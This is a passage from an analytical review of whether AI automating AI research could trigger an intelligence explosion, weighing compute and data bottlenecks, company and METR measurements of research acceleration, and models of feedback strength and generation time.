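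Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute easily replaces labour, companies should switch heavily towards compute as its relative price falls. Their 27 yearly records cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each record combines staff numbers, average pay, the rental price of chips and an estimate of research compute.

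The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58. This means that when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, the companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the measure of compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, so they counted how many of these near-frontier experiments a company could run, dividing its research compute by the compute in its largest training runs. If both grow 100-fold, the first measure rises 100-fold, but the company can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each is 100 times as large. Although compute got cheaper over the decade, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster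 than pay. Companies kept buying these experiments anyway, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them. The second estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answer depends on whether a useful experiment needs a fixed amount of compute or a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest runs, but they say it is unclear whether experiments must grow this way.

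Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is doubtful because taking account of the size of the largest runs changed the result completely, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. It also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way. They describe this as a similar result, although it is on the other side of the threshold that matters most. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

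### Improvements that pay off at scale

A shortage of compute could also keep a company from benefiting fully from ideas it already has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together improved it 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

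Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger effect when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Later refinements to the transformer helped small and large models about equally.

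These trends, extended to the compute used in 2023, could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7. Together, those two changes explain about ten of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency. Both increase efficiency more in larger training runs, so the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of one modern type gets 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no progress when compared with a plain transformer.

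Growth models of AI research usually assume that capability is software quality multiplied by training compute, C = A × T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. Better software raises capability only until *A* reaches *T*, as the table shows.

| Software quality (*A*) | Training compute (*T*) | Capability, usual model | Capability, alternative model |
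|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

In the third row, AI researchers have made the software a hundred times better than in the second, but their new methods would help only in training runs that the company doesn't have the chips for. Progress stalls, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. Real algorithms are unlikely to depend so completely on larger training runs, but even a weaker dependence would matter. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that software progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve *r* and "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* gives 0.6 to 0.95.

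Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide because companies expected to have far more compute every year, so they had little incentive to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would presumably start looking for such methods, though nobody knows how many exist.

The evidence for scale dependence is also thin. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 operations and drew conclusions about runs of up to 10^23, which are 100,000 times as large. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold figure, looked for changes of this kind in the records of published models and found them negligible, though its data were sparse. Ho, writing in early 2026, also notes that AI had improved a lot over the previous year without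 much growth in training compute, which larger runs can't explain but better data might.

### Where the compute goes

Companies' spending gives some idea of how much they value experiments. OpenAI uses most of its research and development compute for experiments instead of final training runs, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found a similar pattern at Chinese companies. At MiniMax, final runs took about 12 percent of R&D compute spending, excluding video models, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 percent.

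GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, but developing it probably took more compute in total, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 suggests that not every advance needs a larger final run, though advances may still need more experiments.

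Little is known about the third use of research compute, running AI systems that do the research. OpenAI has reported how fast the share it devotes to internal coding is growing, but not how large the share is. If the number of chips is fixed, running automated researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments to test their ideas. Tadepalli leaves this division of compute to future work.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

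People who think labour can replace compute expect AI researchers to learn more from small tests. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind, such as testing ideas in runs a thousandth the size of the largest, wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI systems kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, the number of useful experiments could keep growing on the same chips, and progress might accelerate even if labour and experiments were strict complements.

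Gundlach and colleagues' results give this idea some support. The refinements to the transformer since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every model size they tested, so small tests would have measured their value correctly. But those refinements contributed little in total. The two changes that mattered most showed much smaller gains in small models, so a researcher with few chips could have overlooked them.

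Small tests have also misled the field. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The rule favoured larger models too strongly, and companies may have trained inefficiently for years because of it. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models used in the original tests. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, is quoted by Ho as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

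Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a company halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. This helps a great deal if researchers can keep testing ideas on models as good as last year's. It doesn't help if they need models close to the current best, because the same improvement also makes the best model better.

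Some companies already do research with far less compute than their rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI put together, and OpenAI spent more still. DeepSeek nevertheless came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. This is only limited evidence that researchers can make up for a lack of compute, because a follower can use methods that the leaders have already tested at great expense and can train its models on the leaders' outputs. Automated researchers at the leading company could not rely on a more advanced competitor in this way.

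### The supply of human text

Training also needs data, and the supply of human-written text has grown much more slowly than companies' compute. Developers of language models have so far coped by collecting more of the web and selecting from it more carefully. For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI used web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and an open copy of that dataset contains about 9 billion tokens. Modern datasets draw on scrapes of the whole web, from which programs select the pages most likely to improve a model. But the web contains a limited amount of text, and each round of selection leaves less of it.

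Developers can train on the same text more than once, but each repeat helps less. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of slides by a researcher in the field, reports that more than about two passes are especially harmful to "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their network for each token. These models also need more data than ordinary models that take the same computing power to run, and many of the largest models are now of this type.

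Training on problems with checkable answers partly avoids this shortage, because one problem can yield thousands of examples without anyone writing a solution. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from this and other further training. Those gains needed little new web text but more and more compute. Somebody also has to supply the problems and the programs that mark the answers, which is much easier for mathematics than for judging whether a research project is worth starting.

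### How much of the progress comes from data

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that data explains most of it. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of material written to teach mathematics, programming and the other skills that benchmarks test.

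This progress is expensive. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion. AI companies pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and have engineers build copies of websites such as Amazon for models to practise on. Millidge doubts that covering human skills one by one in this way would suddenly lead to superintelligence. He admits that he has no detailed evidence for his claim and, like Ho and Whitfill, proposes testing old and new designs on old and new data.

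For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one openly published training method and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with combinations of them, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much slower than the usual estimates of threefold or more a year.

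The result supports Millidge for small models. Careful selection may matter less for large models, because they have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Patel and Han add that the main value of better methods may have been to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that no small experiment can measure. They also tested only different selections of web text, not text generated by AI.

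The result could make an intelligence explosion either less or more likely. Selecting from a fixed stock of text has limits, so this source of progress could run out. But researchers choose data largely by trial, and automated researchers could run many trials quickly. Ho also thinks that progress from data may depend less on growing training runs than progress from new designs does. If so, companies might achieve an explosion just by building better problems for models to practise on.

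### Data made by machines

A strong model can write more training data. In an early example that Ho describes, a small model called DistilBERT learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT, and kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and a model copied this way doesn't outperform the one it learned from. For an intelligence explosion, AI systems would need to write data better than anything they learned from.

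Forethought thinks AI systems could generate their own training data. A model can work on a problem for a long time, check the result, and train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. It can also write problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Both methods work best when answers can be checked, and Forethought acknowledges that models trained only on generated text often do worse than those also trained on some human writing.

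Forethought expects two delays. The first will come when AI surpasses the best human experts, whom companies now pay to improve their data, because AI will then have to produce better examples from scratch. The second will come with new inventions. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If AI invented a replacement, no such explanations or programs would exist, and the models might be worse at working with it than with the transformer.

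According to Forethought, neither delay would stop progress from accelerating, because each would make every later step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If poor data makes each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each is still faster than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

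The argument fails if the handicap grows. If poor data made the first step take 1.5 times as long, and that multiple itself grew by a factor of 1.5 with each further step, each of the three steps would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. This could happen if better examples need ever longer thinking, because that thinking would have to share a fixed stock of chips with the experiments and the automated researchers. On the other hand, people learn from far less text than any language model does, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. An AI system that discovered how to do it would need much less data of any kind.

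## How much of AI research AI does now, and whether the loop sustains itself

AI systems don't yet make discoveries of that size on their own, but they do a growing share of the everyday work of AI research. Most figures on that share come from AI companies measuring their own work. Outsiders have run fewer tests, with more mixed results.

### What the companies report

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

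Writing code is only part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem and decide what to do about it.

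Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures the share of the work that AI does, which is hard to convert into a gain in speed. If AI did 26 percent of the research instantly and none of the rest, the whole would be only about a third faster, because the other 74 percent would take as long as before. Anthropic also calculated the shares from internal records, including Slack messages, that outsiders can't check.

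The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI's definition is based on the length of the task and Anthropic's on how closely a person supervises, so we can't tell from the two claims which company has automated more.

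People already limit how much AI systems get done. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its people for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct individually were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for someone to answer a question, make a decision or approve a step. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Claude also now writes code faster than people at Anthropic can review it.

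### Carrying out research and choosing it

Anthropic's tests suggest that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks for a faster version that still gives correct results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

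In a more open-ended test, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model did better when trained on correct answers than the weak model did on its own, and the score was the share of that gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

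To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

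In those cases, the researcher had chosen a poor next step. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If the two kinds of case were equally common, a model with these scores would beat the researcher 42 percent of the time. The improvement between models is better evidence than the score, although Claude is grading models from its own family.

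Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI back much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible for the years between major discoveries such as the transformer. But Anthropic's case for continued acceleration then depends on there being enough small improvements left to find.

### What outsiders have found

In 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering tasks in a test called RE-Bench. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Newer agents beat people over much longer periods on problems of this kind.

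In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary research by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions to investigate. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both studies. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but the result fits Anthropic's finding that AI is further along in execution than in judgement.

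Evidence on how much AI speeds up human researchers is less consistent. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks on their own open-source projects when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 METR survey in which technical workers estimated gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. At Anthropic, 130 research staff polled in March 2026 gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI.

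The trial is a good reason to distrust the surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

METR has since measured the pace of progress at Anthropic more directly, in a study that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had access to information about training and compute and to test results for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia*, METR concluded that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to in two. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress has been 1.9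 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR estimates that progress is between 1.3 and 3 times as fast. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and doesn't think growth in compute explains it.

This is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI progress as a whole, and it is newer than Chan and colleagues' description of that progress as largely steady. But the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before publication, and METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more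 than usual.

Anthropic's test for a major effect of AI on research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, just short of the threshold. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below the threshold, and one year is a short time for judging whether an acceleration is sustained.

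### Low apples and high apples

An eightfold increase in code has not produced eightfold progress. Anthropic itself thinks the figure overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Even among changes that work, some matter far more than others.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. The low apples are improvements that the agent is able to find. Suppose that the agent can reach a share *h* of the apples and people can reach all of them. If a lab spends *x* on people and *y* on agents, then:

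share of apples left = h × e^(−mx − ny) + (1 − h) × e^(−mx)

Here *m* and *n* are the rates at which people and agents find the remaining apples within their reach. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick. The table shows a tree of 100 apples, 60 of which the agent can reach, and assumes the agent searches five times as fast as people for the same money (*m* = 0.1, *n* = 0.5).

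| Money spent | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 24 |
| 5 | 39 | 55 |
| 10 | 63 | 60 |
| 20 | 86 | 60 |

A lab that can use both agents and people should spend its first 3.6 units on agents, which pick half the apples on the tree, and then switch to people. A second run of the same agent adds little because it looks for the same apples. So if one run of an agent does as much as one person does in a week, two runs may still do less than two people. From a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of professional work on optimisation problems.

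Their examples come from attempts to train small language models faster. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent work on his training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but he described them as real improvements that fell short of groundbreaking research. In a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, 77 successive records have reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. AI systems helped with only four of the records, two of which gained about 1 percent each by running existing steps more efficiently. Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, saved 21 percent and has since been used to train some very large models.

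METR later used the same contest to measure how quickly the returns fall. Contributors estimate that human work on it costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that an agent found its first improvements more cheaply than that but mostly stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars. The agent's results come from a single run on a problem that people had already worked on extensively, so they can't be extended to AI research in general.

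In the apple-picking model, each new agent brings a jump in progress, after which research returns to the pace that people can sustain, whereas most growth models assume that better AI raises the pace permanently. The loop can still sustain itself if the improvements each agent finds produce a successor that can find enough new ones. Cunningham and Shetty express this condition using METR's time horizon, saying that each doubling of the horizon must improve the agent's research enough to bring more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain to be found.

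The model covers only work that agents do by themselves, which limits what it can explain about AI companies today. Diario Popular reports that Anthropic's researchers use the company's AI systems mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. An assistant that helps people make harder discoveries sooner would speed up human research. Those discoveries also create easier improvements for agents to find, since a new training method comes with dozens of settings to adjust.

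### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent observed

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether the whole loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

The first is *r*, which they set at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. For the third, they use the records of past models. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 (the number *e*) has raised a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. They assume that software which doubles efficiency adds the same 4.5 points. They have almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, so they work out how large it would have to be:

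1 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The gain in research productivity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, per point. With *r* at 1, research effort has to double each time software quality doubles, or progress will slow. The 4.5 points gained with each doubling of software quality must therefore roughly double effective research effort. Anthropic would meet the condition if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which is one point higher, raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

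To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over those points:

4^(1/16) = 1.09

That is a gain of 9 percent per point, well below 15. At 15 percent, the same 16 points would have made researchers more than nine times as productive. At 9 percent, each doubling of software quality would raise research effort by only about half. If twice the effort gives twice the pace, the next doubling would then take about a third longer than the last.

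The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and the next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency triples each year | It grows tenfold | 7% per point is enough |
| Research effort triples each year | It grows fivefold | 23% needed |
| Better software raises ECI as much as more compute does | It raises ECI half as much | 31% needed |
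| Staff are four times as productive | They are twice as productive | 4% observed |
| Research effort rises as much as staff productivity | Staff contribute a third of research effort | 3% observed |

Most of these changes make the loop look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they acknowledge that a gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by less, because research also needs compute. They also combine a survey about one model, Mythos Preview, with the ECI score of another, Opus 4.8. But the change in the first row reverses the conclusion, because Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and at that rate even 9 percent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

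Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Reported gains from AI have also grown from one survey to the next. A two-year average can hide such a change. For example, if the first 8 of the 16 points had raised productivity by 30 percent in total, and the last 8 had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent gain would be about 15 percent per point, almost exactly at the threshold.

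Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he estimated that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 15 percent per point, that puts the current gain at only 1.5 to 3 percent. The shortfall is much smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' headline numbers, which put the gain at 9 percent, more than half the threshold. The two estimates are much closer if staff contribute only a third of research effort, because the observed gain then falls to 3 percent, one fifth of the threshold.

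### When fast progress is not a self-sustaining loop

METR's finding of roughly doubled progress doesn't settle whether the loop sustains itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of progress from the strength of the feedback. He measures the feedback by a reproduction number, which has the same threshold of 1 as Yudkowsky's *k*:

R = (share of the gain that reaches the next system × gain in research productivity) / rise in difficulty

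Suppose a step in capability makes research 20 percent more productive but makes the next step 15 percent harder. If only half of the gain reaches the next system, because of slow reviews or a shortage of experiments, R is 0.5 × 20/15, or 0.67. If a company removed those bottlenecks and kept 90 percent of the gain, R would be 1.2. The company could therefore raise R above the threshold of 1 by reorganising its work, without a more capable model.

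In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R, so progress can be fast even when R is below 1. A loop that has just crossed that threshold grows so slowly at first that nobody could tell it from ordinary progress. To find out whether R is above 1, researchers would have to measure the gain and the rising difficulty over several rounds of development, which nobody has done for an AI company.

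Studying a single company may also miss part of the loop. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together their R is 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent figure and METR's study both rely on data from inside Anthropic, and neither measures how much Anthropic's improvements help its competitors.

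### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI progress was to speed up sharply by 2029. METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with better software. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

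A little over a year after the panel's forecasts, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a tripling at the top of its range. The estimate covers only one company and uses a different measure, but it makes the superforecasters' 8 percent look low, since the panel's question has more than two years left.

Company leaders' shorter-term forecasts and goals have had mixed results. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude's measured share of merged code was above 80 percent at Anthropic, where adoption was probably faster than almost anywhere else. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026, and it announced on time that it had succeeded, by its own definition and measurements. It will be harder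 to claim that Clark's forecast has been met when it hasn't, because the forecast requires AI to do the whole job without people. In August 2026, none of the work Anthropic measured had reached that level.

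## How fast each round could go, in software, chips and factories

Even an AI system that could do all the research without people would need time to train and test its successor. Generation time is how long one round of the loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. Most growth models of AI research leave it out, because they represent progress as a smooth curve on which every improvement helps immediately. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that generation time largely determines the shape of the growth.

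### Rounds that keep getting shorter

Suppose every round doubles an AI system's capability. If each round takes six months, capability grows exponentially, quadrupling every year. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the lengths add up to 12 months, so infinitely many rounds fit within a year. The table adds a case in which the rounds halve in length until they reach a minimum of one month.

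| Month | Every round takes six months | Rounds keep halving | Rounds halve down to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 11.99 | 2 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 12 | 4 | no value | 16 |
| 18 | 8 | no value | 1,024 |
| 24 | 16 | no value | 65,536 |

If each round takes at least one month, capability never reaches infinity. Growth becomes exponential again, at 4,096-fold a year instead of fourfold. The last two columns are indistinguishable for the first 11 months.

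If every round takes the same time, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains. Suppose each round takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after two and a half years. That is far faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite because only a finite number of rounds have happened. A smooth equation with the same feedback goes to infinity after six months.

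If the rounds keep halving in length, on the other hand, adding just 1 to capability each time would take it to infinity within the year. So would adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, because the sum of that series has no upper limit. But the rounds have to shrink quickly. If they take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months and so on (six divided by the number of the round), the first hundred take 31 months, the first thousand take 45, and the total time keeps growing without limit.

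Ord thinks generation time is very unlikely to approach zero, so he expects growth faster than exponential to be much more common than growth to infinity in finite time. In the first phase of a possible explosion he describes, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. In the second, AI shortens the rounds and growth speeds up. In the third, the rounds can't get any shorter and growth settles into a much faster exponential. Eventually it levels off. Extending the curve from the second phase would greatly overestimate growth in the third.

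This is a good objection to the infinities in the growth models, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require infinite growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up again, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

### A test for growth to infinity

Ord also gives a general test for smooth growth. Let *f(A)* be the speed at which capability grows when it has reached level *A*. A small step *dA* then takes a time of *dA/f(A)*, and adding up all the steps gives:

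time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the total is finite, capability goes to infinity on that date. For *f(A)* = A² and a starting level of 1, the total is 1. For *f(A)* = A, the total is infinite because every doubling takes equally long. Between these two cases is:

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log *A*, which rises without limit, so the curve eventually grows faster than any exponential. But *A* would take infinite time to become infinite, so the curve has no vertical asymptote. Starting from 10, an exponential with the same initial growth rate reaches 100 after one unit of time, 1,000 after two and 10,000 after three. Ord's curve reaches about 520, 24 million and 10^20 at the same times.

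Ord suggests that such growth could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. This is a narrow case among smooth equations, and he accepts that it could easily be ruled out if research keeps getting harder.

A few years of data can't settle whether growth will go to infinity, because the test depends on the whole curve. If capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, that might look like the start of a hyperbola. But if the pattern continued, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. An *r* above 1 at today's level of AI is also only limited evidence about much higher levels. A falling doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that rounds are getting shorter, because each round may be achieving more in the same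 time. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

Ord's test partly solves the problem of scale that Chalmers raised, because if *A* goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system that succeeds 99 percent of the time fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time fails once in 1,000. At 100 percent, the number of tasks between failures is infinite. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean that a model never failed at tasks like METR's, but the model might still be worse than people at other things.

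### Training from scratch

Some software improvements take very little time. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, and training an existing model further is much faster than building a new one. But Ord expects a system that improved only its scaffolding to run out of gains quickly. OpenAI kept improving one base model for 18 months, which suggests that further training can improve a system a good deal more than scaffolding changes can.

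Training a leading model from scratch took about three months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs are lengthening by a factor of 1.4 each year and could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. Companies lengthen runs because this lets the same chips train a larger model, but an intelligence explosion would require shorter runs.

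Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it. Davidson starts from a rough estimate that, after full automation, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of research doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. To double the pace of the whole loop, a company must also halve its training time. It can do this with one more doubling of efficiency, by training an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

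Retraining matters more if the feedback is strong. In Chan and colleagues' example of an explosion, the pace of research doubles after about 2.6 software doublings. An extra doubling for retraining would raise that to 3.6, an increase of almost 40 percent.

Davidson assumes in his calculation that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. He also modelled a sudden start, in which software efficiency is already doubling about once a month, roughly ten times the usual pace, when full automation arrives. The table shows how many months this model takes to go to infinity.

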